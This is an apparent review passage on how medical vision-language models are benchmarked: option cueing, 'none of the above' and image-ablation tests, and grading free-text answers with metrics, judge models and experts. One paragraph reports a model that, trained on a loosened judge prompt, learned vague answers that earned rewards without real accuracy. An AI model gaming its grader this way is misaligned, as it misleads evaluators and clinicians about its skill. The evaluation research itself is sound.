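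The formula also assumes that a model solves in closed form every question it solves in open form, which is rarely quite true. In the previous section's invented example of 400 questions, g is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. But the two-by-two table shows that the model failed 200 questions in open form and got 100 of those right with options, so the true rate is 0.50. The formula gives a lower figure because it subtracts the 20 questions that the model solved in open form but got wrong with options.

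In general, g calculated from two overall scores is no higher than the true rate. It can be negative, as it would be for the small models in *ReMedQA* that often did better without options. When the answers to individual questions are available, it is better to count the rescued ones directly.

Different causes can produce the same value of g. With four options, a g of 0.38 is consistent with a model that recognises the answer to 18% of the questions it failed and guesses on the rest. It is equally consistent with a model that recognises none of the answers but rules out enough options to have an average 38% chance of guessing correctly.

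### When options change the order of models

Rearranging the formula gives

closed = g + (1 − g) × open

If all models have the same g, and g is below 1, their closed scores are higher than their open scores but put the models in the same order. The order can change only if g differs between models.

If g is the same for all models, their scores move closer together. With g at 0.4, a 10-point lead in open form becomes a 6-point lead in closed form, which is harder to distinguish from chance on a small test.

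A modest difference in g can reverse a close result. Suppose model A scores 50% in open form and model B scores 45%. If A's g is 0.40, it scores 70% with options. B then scores higher than A if B's g is above about 0.455.

The second MMBU experiment measured accuracy, and its results show how much g varies among recent models. The scores below are for whole-image classification, and the rescue rates are calculated from them.

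| Model | Closed (%) | Open (%) | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.0 | 32.2 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 55.3 | 26.2 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8 | 23.8 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.4 | 22.8 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.3 | 27.2 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48.0 | 20.1 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.9 | 28.3 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.8 | 16.9 | 0.36 |

Seven of the eight rates lie between 0.35 and 0.40. The exception, GPT-6 Astra, ranks second in open form but seventh with options. With a g of 0.38, it would have scored about 55.5% with options and ranked second in both formats. D'Cunha and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

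The rescue rate can also change which model appears to depend more on the options. On the rewritten MMMU questions, the weaker model, InternVL3-8B, had the larger format gap (27.9 points, against 19.8 for GPT-5). But GPT-5 had the higher rescue rate (g = 0.49, against 0.41) because it failed far fewer questions in open form.

### Cueing in medical exams

Medical educators noticed the same effect in students and call it cueing. Schuwirth and colleagues examined it in 1996, and Veloski and colleagues raised the practical objection in the title of a 1999 article, "Patients Don't Present with Five Choices". *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* cites scores 11 points higher on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones.

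Newble and colleagues found in 1979 that the difference between formats was larger for junior and less competent students than for competent doctors. Weaker candidates could gain more from options without being better at using them. They fail more open-ended questions, so they would gain more even if options helped every candidate correctly answer the same share of the questions they had failed.

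When people answer a question in both formats, the first version can affect their answer to the second. In *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, students answered identical questions in both formats, with the order of the formats chosen at random, and could not return to a finished part. For a model, asking each version in a new conversation is enough.

Educators disagree about how much cueing matters. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) acknowledges the criticism that multiple-choice questions reduce the task to selecting an answer instead of generating one. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* quotes Sam and colleagues, who argue that students who use cues to rule out wrong options get better exam results without getting better at diagnosing patients.

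*Different written assessment methods* (Schuwirth and Van Der Vleuten, 2004) concludes that the competence a question tests depends more on what it asks than on how the candidate records the answer. *Knowledge maps* adds that the evidence doesn't show that open-ended questions test higher-order thinking better than well-written multiple-choice questions do. *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* suggests that a higher multiple-choice average may not matter if open questions add no information, since examiners can adjust the grades. A single adjustment would work for models only if their rescue rates were similar.

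Recognition is also a clinical skill, and it matters when someone has already named the possibilities. For example, a referring doctor may ask whether a scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a second reader may check a colleague's report, or a radiologist may assign a lesion to a category on a fixed scale. A model that can't name a disease unaided might still be useful for these tasks. It would be much less useful as the first reader of a scan, when nobody has suggested a diagnosis, or for spotting an abnormality that the referring doctor didn't ask about.

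### When the right answer is missing

A doctor's shortlist can omit the correct diagnosis, and a safe assistant would then reject every item on it. Researchers test this by replacing the correct option with "none of the above". The test also shows whether a model worked out the answer or just picked the most plausible option, since a model that can work out the answer should choose "none of the above".

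Liu and colleagues ran this test on MMMU and MMLU-Pro. Often a model's written reasoning reached the right answer, or correctly rejected the wrong options, but the model still chose a wrong option. In one case the reasoning arrived at "forest" but the model chose "home". They report that such mismatches rose from 18% in the normal format to 50% with "none of the above". For the four vision-language models they list individually, the average rose from 17.5% to 55.9%.

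Liu and colleagues counted mismatches only on questions that a model got right normally and wrong after the change. These percentages therefore describe how models fail when the key is missing, and can't be used as an overall failure rate.

The same experiment gives weaker evidence that models memorise answer positions. On MMMU, eight models chose the originally correct letter between 31% and 43% of the time, even though it now labelled a different option. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the test before. But they don't report how often this would happen by chance, and picking at random among three wrong options can produce the old letter up to a third of the time.

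In *ReMedQA*, this change lowered accuracy more than any other. GPT-5-mini scored 64.1%, compared with at least 80.8% on each of the other six versions of the same questions. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, scored 5.9%, compared with at least 40.7% on the others.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a medical version in *MedVH*, using 500 questions about chest X-rays and other medical images. CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist, scored 45.8% when the correct answer was listed and 25.8% when "none of the above" was correct. LLaVA-Med fell from 16.4% to 2.8%. GPT-4V hardly changed, at 26.2% and 24.4%, but its accuracy was already low. These are older models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The newer pathology test by Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness. SlideChat's score fell below 40.7%, which is what always choosing the most common letter would have scored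 on the original questions.

This test can mislead, as a result in *MedVH* shows. LLaVA's score rose from 28.0% to 47.8% when the correct option was missing. Gu and colleagues attribute the rise to a tendency to choose "none of the above". LLaVA also improved on two other tasks when they worded the correct option that way.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* removes this advantage. In questions with k options, it replaces the correct answer with "none of the above" in one question out of k, and a wrong one in the rest. A model that always chooses "none of the above" then scores 1/k, the same as random guessing.

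## Checking whether the image was needed

A model can correctly answer a multiple-choice question about a scan without using the scan. The question text may describe the patient well enough to suggest the diagnosis, or the right option may stand out by its wording. Evaluators check for this with ablations, in which they remove or change one part of the question at a time and run the model again.

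### What each test isolates

Take the earlier question about a pneumothorax, and suppose that its stem also mentions a tall young man with sudden chest pain.

1. *Options only.* The model sees the four answers and nothing else. Any score above chance comes from the options themselves, for instance because the correct one is longer or more precise than the others.
2. *Question and options.* This is the no-image test. The rise over step 1 measures what the question text contributes. In this example, the patient's history alone points to a pneumothorax.
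3. *Full input.* The rise over step 2 is what the image adds for a model that already has the text.
4. *Image swapped.* The text stays the same, but a new image shows one of the distractors, such as a pleural effusion. A model that reads the image should change its answer.

The first two steps show whether a question can be answered without the image, but not how the model answered it in step 3. A model that could have relied on the history may still have used the X-ray. The image swap tests more directly whether it did.

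The prompt also affects scores on the no-image test. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) removed the images from specialist exam questions without telling the models. They did this because an earlier study, MIRAGE, had found that models score much lower when told to guess without an image than when the prompt lets them assume there is one. No-image scores are therefore comparable only if the models received the same instructions.

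### Scores at each step

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, ran the first three steps on 7,706 questions from six medical image benchmarks. These include MedXpertQA-MM, the medical part of MMMU, and picture quizzes from two journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. They also tried giving models the image and options without the question text. Random guessing would score about 22%.

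| Input | Open models, average (%) | MedGemma-27B (%) | Qwen3.5-27B (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 29.7 | 18.6 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| Image and options | 43.8 | 32.2 | 47.9 | 52.3 |
| Question and options | 54.0 | 43.9 | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| Full input | 62.6 | 48.0 | 68.0 | 73.3 |

The average covers 13 configurations of open-weight models, counting a model's thinking and non-thinking modes separately. The 13 open-weight models that the paper lists individually average 52.4% with full input, which is about 10 points lower. They average 46.5% in the no-image test and 27.7% in the options-only test. The average therefore depends on which configurations it includes, but in both sets of figures the models keep about four fifths of their above-chance score when the image is removed.

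Adding the image raises the score by 14.1 points when the model otherwise has only the answer options, but by only 8.7 points when it also has the question text, because the image and the question partly provide the same information. Stronger models tend to gain more from the image. When added to the text, it raises the score by nearly 12 points for GPT-5.4, about 4 for MedGemma-27B and 2 for the small Qwen3-VL-2B.

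### Cues in the wording of the options

The options-only average is 7 or 8 points above chance, so the options must contain some clues. To measure how useful these clues are, Wang and colleagues trained a small model to guess the answer from the options, their lengths and the name of the dataset. It scored 38.1% on questions it had not seen in training. On one dataset, MedThinkVQA, where chance is 20%, it scored 57.8%. Ordinary models use only some of these clues, but a model further trained on similar questions could learn to use more.

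They then measured the effect of single cues by rewriting the options. For option length, they chose 306 questions in which the correct option was longer than every distractor. They had GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two distractors without changing the correct option. They ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version, and did the same for two other cues.

| Cue removed | Questions | Mean change (points) | GPT-5.4 | Largest drop |
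|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.6 | −1.8 | −10.7 (Qwen3.5-2B) |
| Only the correct option specifies a place, direction, source or similar detail | 101 | −4.8 | −0.5 | −8.1 (Qwen3-VL-32B) |
| Distractors contain implausible words such as "always" or "never" | 101 | −3.5 | −1.4 | −7.1 (MedGemma-4B) |

In the length experiment, models chose the lengthened distractors 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often. A longer distractor may also be more convincing because it contains more detail, so the team tried shortening the correct option instead and showed the models only the options. The models then chose the correct option 6.8 points less often, which supports length as the cause. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled rewrites medically valid.

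These drops apply only to questions that contain the cue. The 306 questions are 4% of the total, so repairing them would lower a model's overall score by about 0.3 points. The correct option is the single longest in 21.6% of all questions, but even if the effect were as large on all of those, the overall drop would be 1.4 points. Length alone therefore can't explain the high no-image scores. It could still affect a close ranking, since the cue barely affects GPT-5.4's score but greatly affects those of some smaller models.

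The medical content of the options can also reveal the answer. One question in the Polish exam shows a head CT and asks which statement about the pathology is false. Four options describe an epidural haematoma, a bleed between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. The fifth describes how a different bleed, a subdural haematoma, usually arises. Someone who knows the two conditions can tell that the fifth option doesn't match the others without seeing the CT or even the question.

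Pokrywka and colleagues found that models scored above the 20% chance level when given only the answer options, on their 286 image questions and on 480 text-only questions from the same exams. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 42.9% on the text-only set. Such a score can reflect medical knowledge, but it doesn't show that a model can read a CT.

### Questions that should need the image

Without the image, the text of the question usually helps a model more than the options do. How much it helps depends on the benchmark. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from NEJM and JAMA questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on NEJM, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on JAMA. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 30 points on NEJM and 1 point on JAMA.

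Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks rated JAMA as mostly solvable from the text. Its questions give a patient's history, which a good doctor would also use to narrow the diagnosis. A correct answer without the image can therefore reflect sound clinical reasoning, but it is misleading to present the score as evidence that the model can interpret images. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that a detail such as the patient's age or a visible chest tube may be necessary evidence in one question and an unintended giveaway in another.

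Legitimate inference from the history is a much weaker explanation for correct answers without the image in the next test, because Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without it. Many stems contain little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Each question has five options, so chance is 20%. The team ran the questions with and without the image, shuffled the options, and replaced the distractors with options from unrelated questions.

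| Model | Image (%) | No image (%) | No image, options shuffled (%) | No image, all distractors replaced (%) | Image, all distractors replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 17.1 | 92.6 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 20.0 | 89.1 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 84.0 |

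Four of the five models scored well above chance without the image. GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often refused to answer, which is safer when the scan is missing but counts as an error under ordinary accuracy. The other models didn't abstain even when the team replaced one distractor with "Unknown". GPT-5's no-image score rose from 37.7% to 42.9% with this change, which suggests that it treated "Unknown" as one more option to rule out.

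Replacing all four distractors brought the no-image scores down to about chance, so the models' success without the image must have depended on the original options. The models may have remembered the published questions, or the original distractors may have been a clue because the question writers chose them to resemble the correct answer. This experiment doesn't distinguish between those explanations.

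With the image present, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%. The images and correct answers had not changed, so a multiple-choice score for image reading depends heavily on how plausible the distractors are.

The evidence from shuffling is weaker. Without the image, shuffling lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points, or 10 of the 175 questions, and did not lower o4-mini's. With the image, it raised GPT-5's score by 4.6 points. Changes of this size on 175 questions could be due to chance.

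A benchmark outside medicine gives a better idea of how much it matters that models remember questions. For *VMMU*, Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) collected Vietnamese questions from school exams, driving tests and IQ tests, and judged that 93% of them required the image. Five commercial models still averaged 51.5% without it, against a chance level of 25.9%. When the team sorted Gemini 3 Pro's no-image answers, 78% relied on subject knowledge or on ruling out options. About 10% included a claim to remember the question. The team could match only 56 of those 253 claims to the original exam, and dropping these questions changed the models' average score by less than 0.1 points.

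Memorised questions therefore explain little of the VMMU result. But the finding may not apply to the NEJM questions, because a physics problem often contains enough text to rule out impossible answers, while "What is the diagnosis?" does not.

The Polish exam offers some evidence in the models' favour. Pokrywka and colleagues classed 140 of their questions as depending mainly on the image. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from the image on these questions than on the other 146. Its score rose from 54.3% without the image to 73.6% with it on the image-dependent questions, and from 80.8% to 84.3% on the others. The much weaker LLaVA-Bielik gained nothing on the image-dependent questions, scoring 29.3% without the image and 28.6% with it.

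### Swapping the image

For the image swap, Gu and colleagues used 40 NEJM questions whose answers depend closely on the image. They replaced each image with one that matched a distractor, which made that distractor the correct answer, and left the wording of the question and options unchanged.

| Model | Original image (%) | Swapped image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8 | 47.5 |
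| o3 | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 71.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 41.7 |

The paper interprets the drops as reliance on learned pairings between images and answers. But the scores on the swapped images are also evidence that the models used those images. If GPT-5 had ignored the images, it would have repeated its earlier answers. Since 83.3% of those were the old correct option, at most 16.7% could have matched the new one. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, so the new images must have changed many of its answers.

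In one question, the original picture showed dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, and GPT-5 identified it. It also answered correctly when the researchers substituted pictures of endocarditis and lichen planus, but when the new picture showed porphyria, it again answered "dermatomyositis".

The drop may also overstate the problem, because the new pictures may have been harder to interpret. The team found them through an image search and checked that each showed the right disease, but acknowledges that they may have been less clear than the originals. A fairer test would first have specialists answer the swapped questions.

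A model can also use an image without recognising the disease, for instance by following an arrow drawn on it. When Wang and colleagues erased such marks from 200 images, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-5.4-mini but hardly changed for GPT-5.4. In a separate check, they found 65 questions where text inside the image revealed or strongly hinted at the answer. Part of the score gained from adding an image can therefore come from labels and arrows.

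### Similar scores, different use of the scans

Two models can score almost the same with images and very differently without them. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 3D cancer imaging. The researchers made 33,870 multiple-choice questions from one institution's private radiology reports, so the models can't have seen the questions in training. They then retested three of their five models with a blank image in place of the scans.

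On liver CT questions written from the radiologists' findings, MedGemma-27B scored 65% with the scans and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62%. With a blank image, MedGemma scored 36% and Claude scored 61%. Only MedGemma's score depended on the scans, which would not have been clear without the blank-image test.

Claude's scores hardly changed in most of the other comparisons either. On questions about brain MRI findings, it scored about 81% both with and without the scans. Liu and colleagues used an equivalence test to support the claim that the image made no real difference. They chose a margin of 5 points in advance and required the interval around the difference to lie within it. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because a test is small.

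Claude met this standard in seven of its ten comparisons. In the other three, it did better without the scans, by 6.5, 13.3 and 16.3 points. All three used questions with standardised answers taken from a reporting checklist. Some of these answers may be easy to guess from how common a finding is. For example, about 92% of the checklist questions on brain MRI had yes/no answers.

Image quality may explain part of this. The models couldn't scroll through a scan and instead received 144 slices tiled into one picture, with each slice at most about 128 pixels wide. Still, the tiled pictures contained usable information, since MedGemma gained 29 points from them on the liver CT questions. GPT-5.2 gained 12 to 16 points on liver MRI, but this gain looks larger because its scores without the scans were below chance.

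### A test set with fewer shortcuts

Another response is to keep only questions that models can't answer from the text. Wang and colleagues started with 4,432 questions from MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and the medical part of MMMU. They selected questions that were difficult and depended on the image, then repaired or removed those with known shortcuts. The final set, also called MedQA-MM, has 1,000 questions.

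| Input | Average accuracy on MedQA-MM (%) |
|---|---|
| Options only | 12.3 |
| Question and options | 5.2 |
| Image and options | 28.5 |
| Full input | 26.6 |

Models can't do well on this set from the text alone. But removing shortcuts doesn't explain text-only scores of 5% and 12%, because random guessing would score between 20% and 26%. The likely cause is the selection, which seems to have favoured questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer.

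The full-input score is also close to chance, and slightly below the score without the question text. To find out why, the team had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 300 wrong answers from three models. It judged that in 32 of them the question text had distracted the model from decisive evidence in the image. Medical experts separately classified 70 errors and attributed 29 to faults in the question or data, 21 to reasoning and 15 to misreading the image. A low score on this set therefore partly reflects flawed questions. The team describes the set only as "shortcut-mitigated", so some shortcuts may remain.

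### Whether open-ended questions solve the problem

Removing the answer options eliminates the cues in their wording and makes a lucky guess much less likely, but the question text can still give away the answer. If it describes a tall young man with sudden chest pain, a model can write "pneumothorax" without using the X-ray.

MMBU is the only benchmark discussed here with a no-image test in both formats. D'Cunha and colleagues ran five models with and without the images. In the closed format, all five scored higher with the images. Three models scored between 0.20 and 0.23 without them, slightly above the random baseline of 0.18.

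In the open format, Qwen3-VL-32B gained 0.101 from the image, while OctoMed-7B, a medical model, gained only 0.003. Removing the options therefore did not make OctoMed's score depend on the image. The model may still have detected something relevant in the images but failed to name it precisely enough. Open scores this low also leave little room for a difference to show.

The benchmark is a fairly mild test of whether the text gives away the answer, because its questions are about what is visible and contain little patient history. Annotators were instructed to avoid disease names and any hint of malignancy in its most detailed prompts. Open-ended versions of exam questions with long case histories could be much easier to answer without the image.

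An open-ended comparison therefore needs its own no-image test, with the same questions and grading as the main run. The 1/K chance level no longer applies, so a better baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer for each type of question.

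## Grading answers written in free text

An open-ended score depends on who or what grades the answers. Given the same answers from a model, a grader that rejects correct synonyms lowers the score and widens the format gap, while one that accepts vague answers raises the score and narrows the gap.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *PeFoMed*, graded one model's answers to VQA-RAD in three ways.

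| Grading method | Closed questions (%) | Open questions (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 87.1 | 62.6 | 24.5 |
| Ten human raters | 87.6 | 77.7 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4 | 87.5 | 79.9 | 7.6 |

VQA-RAD's closed and open sets contain different questions, so none of these differences is a true format gap. But the change from one row to the next comes from the grading alone and affects the open questions almost exclusively.

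The paired ROUNDS cases show the same effect. Fang and colleagues first compared each open answer with the original options using a text-similarity rule, then passed the unresolved answers to a judge model. Their seven models average 35.0% with the rule alone, about 42 points below the multiple-choice average, and 57.0% with the judge model added, about 20 points below it.

### Six ways to mark "collapsed lung"

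Suppose the reference answer to the chest X-ray question is "pneumothorax" and a model writes "collapsed lung". The two mean the same thing in everyday English, but radiologists also use "collapse" for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air for another reason, such as a blocked airway. Most doctors would probably accept the answer, but a strict one might want to know what the model meant.

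*Exact match* checks whether the two strings are identical, usually after ignoring capitals and punctuation. "Collapsed lung" gets 0. In *PeFoMed*, exact match also rejected "chest x-ray" for "x-ray", "head" for "pancreatic head" and "bilateral" for "both". It especially penalizes models that write in full sentences. When Liu, Tang and colleagues trained their model only on image captions, its exact-match score on SLAKE's open questions fell from 23.9% to 11.6%, while its score from GPT-4 rose from 47.0% to 50.0%.

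*Token F1* gives credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

"Collapsed lung" and "pneumothorax" have no word in common, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0. Some other answers do better:

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token recall | Token F1 |
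|---|---|---|---|---|
| pneumothorax | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| collapsed lung | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| no pneumothorax | no | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

The answer that denies the finding has a higher F1 than two of the correct ones. Recall alone is even easier to satisfy because it doesn't penalize extra words, so a model could name ten diseases and get full credit if one is correct. Published results for LLaVA-Med, an early medical vision-language model, use token recall for open questions and exact match for closed ones. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects a change of metric as well as a change of format.

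*BERTScore* compares texts by meaning instead of spelling. A language model turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities into a precision, a recall and an F1. "Collapsed lung" should therefore get some credit when the reference answer is "pneumothorax". But "left pneumothorax" and "right pneumothorax" also score as very similar, although confusing them could lead a doctor to put a chest drain in the wrong side. Because the score is a degree of similarity, a tester who wants a percentage of correct answers also has to choose a cut-off.

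*Rules written per question* list the acceptable answers in advance, for example "pneumothorax", "collapsed lung" and "PTX". They apply the same standard to every model and cost almost nothing to run. However, they reject correct answers that nobody listed, such as "air in the pleural space". A rule that only searches for a keyword would also accept "no pneumothorax".

A *judge model* reads the answer and the reference and decides whether they match. Most current language models would probably match "collapsed lung" with "pneumothorax", since the first usually means the second. A judge can also wrongly accept a related but different disease, and its decisions depend on its instructions.

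*Human experts* can consult the image and the question when grading an answer, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. The ten raters in *PeFoMed*, four clinical staff and six medical students, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 on short answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The score on open questions still varied between raters, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

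### What a judge sees and what it must check

For the open classification tasks in MMBU's main comparison, D'Cunha and colleagues gave their judge, Qwen3-32B, only the model's response and the reference answer. They instructed it to require strict biomedical equivalence and to check explicitly for negation, side of the body, severity, uncertainty and diagnostic specificity. If the reference were "small left pneumothorax", a judge following these instructions should reject "no pneumothorax", "right pneumothorax", "large left pneumothorax" and "lung abnormality".

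Because the judge doesn't see the image, it can't replace the reference with its own diagnosis. But hiding the question can make a correct answer look incomplete. In the *PeFoMed* example, "head" is a complete answer only because the question asks which part of the pancreas contains the mass. A judge given only "head" and "pancreatic head" could reasonably mark the answer as too vague.

D'Cunha and colleagues also compared Qwen3-32B's decisions with those of two other judges, Gemma4-31B and Claude Sonnet 5. The paper gives no agreement rates, so readers can't tell how much a different judge would have changed the scores.

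The judge in ROUNDS, GPT-5-mini, instead matches each answer to one of the original options, or to none. It is given the question but isn't told which option is correct. It is instructed to treat a disease at a different stage or severity as the same condition, whereas the MMBU judge has to check severity. It must not accept a complication of the disease, or another disease that doctors would consider for the same symptoms. The list of options may make this judge more lenient, since an imprecise answer can still be closer to one option than to the rest.

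Loose instructions are a particular problem when developers also train models on a judge's decisions. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) trained a text-only medical model to write ranked lists of answers, with rewards based on a judge's decisions. When the judge's prompt was simplified, the model learned to write vague or grouped answers. These earned higher rewards in training, but the model scored only 26.2% on ranked lists under the normal evaluation, compared with 48.7% for the model trained with the full prompt. *MediX-R1* (Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) trains with both a judge's strict yes/no decision and a similarity score from medical text vectors, which is meant to catch paraphrases.

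### How well judges agree with people

For ROUNDS, two resident physicians independently reviewed 70 diagnoses, five that the judge had accepted and five it had rejected for each model. They didn't know the judge's decision, the reference answer or which model had written the diagnosis. They chose the same option as the judge in 80.7% of ratings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (another measure of agreement beyond chance). Agreement between the two residents was only slightly higher, at 84.6% of the diagnoses and a kappa of 0.75.

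The judge's errors were nearly all false matches, though, and an agreement rate alone would not show this leniency. The residents' ratings confirmed 46 of the 67 matches it accepted (68.7%) and found only one valid match among its 68 rejections. In most of the unconfirmed matches, the model had named a disease linked to the reference answer or a narrower version of it.

Judge models do better on short factual answers. Liu and colleagues checked two ways of grading in ReVeL, using 600 responses to the rewritten general benchmarks. One sent every response to a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini. The other, ReVeL's usual method, used rules for most questions and a judge for the rest.

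| Responses | Grading | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks | Judge alone | 96.4 | 2.0 | 97.3 |
| All four benchmarks | Rules and judge | 96.8 | 0.3 | 98.5 |
| MMMU | Judge alone | 100 | 5.4 | 97.3 |
| MMMU | Rules and judge | 93.2 | 1.3 | 96.0 |

Rules improved the overall result mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. On MMMU, however, the judge alone was slightly more accurate, and the rules rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the synonym lists were incomplete.

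Model judges agree less with human raters as answers get longer. In *PeFoMed*, GPT-4 and human raters scored 100 generated chest X-ray reports against the originals from 0 to 4. GPT-4's average score was 3.08 and the humans' was 2.24. GPT-4 gave the top mark to 49% of the reports, compared with 17% for the humans. Its average hardly changed over ten runs, so repeating the grading would not have revealed the disagreement with the humans.

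In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of automatic metrics on longer medical answers. They collected 16,041 expert ratings of answers to patients' questions, some with photographs of skin conditions or wounds, and measured how closely each metric followed the experts' ratings. The table gives the average of three correlation coefficients for the English questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

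| Metric | Skin photographs | Wound photographs | Text-only health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L (shared word sequences) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| BLEURT (trained on human ratings) | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

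Counting shared words is almost useless for measuring the quality of these answers. The judge models are the most dependable across the three sets, but a correlation of 0.4 is modest, and BERTScore or BLEURT is sometimes just as good. On the Chinese versions of the skin questions, BERTScore matched the judges, which Yim and colleagues attribute to shorter answers. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

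A judge model needs a reference answer even when it is given the photograph. Without one, the average correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the experts' was 0.18 on the skin questions and 0.24 on the wound questions. One reference raised the correlation to 0.42 on skin and 0.32 on wounds. Adding a second and third raised the wound correlation to 0.38 but didn't help on the skin questions, where the doctors' answers sometimes differed.

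### Partial answers and several right answers

The answer "lung cancer" is partly right when the reference answer is "adenocarcinoma of the lung". A yes/no grader can only give it full credit or none, so many studies add a half mark. Yim and colleagues used 0, 0.5 and 1 for most of their ratings. The half mark is hard to apply consistently. One answer in their data suggested parapsoriasis, a skin disease, and advised seeing a dermatologist, while most of the reference answers said psoriasis. Given the same instructions, GPT-4o scored it 0 and Gemini scored it 0.5.

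Half marks also make an average harder to interpret. A model that is half right every time scores 50%, and so does a model that is completely right on half the questions and wrong on the rest. A results table can avoid this by listing the shares of full, half and zero marks.

Grading can also go wrong when the reference gives one diagnosis but the case supports several. Taveekitworachai and colleagues re-scored their model's ranked lists for 1,149 questions from MedQA, a text-only exam benchmark, using extra answers that experts had accepted as valid. Exact match with the single reference had counted 233 lists as correct. Another 43 lists contained one of the other valid answers, which raised the number of lists with an acceptable answer by almost a fifth.

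Those extra answers came from experts who had studied the cases. A judge that accepts any plausible diagnosis would be a poor substitute for them, because a patient's history can make many diagnoses plausible and the image may rule out all but one. It is safer for clinicians to decide which answers are acceptable before anyone sees the models' replies.

### Ranked lists

Doctors often write a differential diagnosis, a list of possible diseases with the most likely first. A grader can give full credit if the reference answer appears anywhere in the list, or use the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer. If the reference is pneumothorax, the list "pleural effusion, pneumothorax, emphysema" has a reciprocal rank of 1/2. A list without the right answer gets 0, and the average over all questions is the mean reciprocal rank.

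The choice of grading method can remove the format gap or reverse it. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's averages over four text-only benchmarks in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*.

| Answer format and grading | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.7 |
| One short answer, exact match | 10.9 |
| One short answer, judge model | 49.2 |
| Ranked list, right answer anywhere, judge model | 68.5 |
| Ranked list, mean reciprocal rank, judge model | 58.9 |

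The comparison is not strictly paired, because a language model left out questions that it couldn't convert to open form. Still, compared with the multiple-choice score, the open-ended score is 48 points lower with exact match and 9.5 points lower with a judge, while the list score is higher. Gemini's lists had 3.4 items on average, so it had several chances to name the reference answer. Such a list may be useful to a doctor, but its score doesn't measure how often the model gets a single diagnosis right.

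Without a limit on length, a model can raise its score by naming more diseases. MedGemma-4B's lists averaged 95 items. Reciprocal rank gives less credit for a correct answer that appears later in the list, but it doesn't penalise extra answers. A tester can remove the advantage of long lists by counting only the first three or five items.

### Refusals

Most benchmarks count an answer as wrong if the model says it can't make a diagnosis from the information given. Fang and colleagues also tested instructions that allowed a model to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. With these instructions, GPT-5-mini abstained on 5.3% of cases, and its accuracy over all cases was 72.9%, compared with 75.9% when the instructions didn't mention abstaining.

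If a model answers c of n cases correctly and abstains on b, its accuracy is c/n over all cases and c/(n − b) over the cases it answered. For example, MedGemma-27B scored 61.4% over all cases and Med42-70B 58.4%, a lead of 3 points. But MedGemma abstained on 11.9% of cases and Med42 on 0.2%, so over the cases each answered, MedGemma led by 11 points, with 69.6% against 58.5%.

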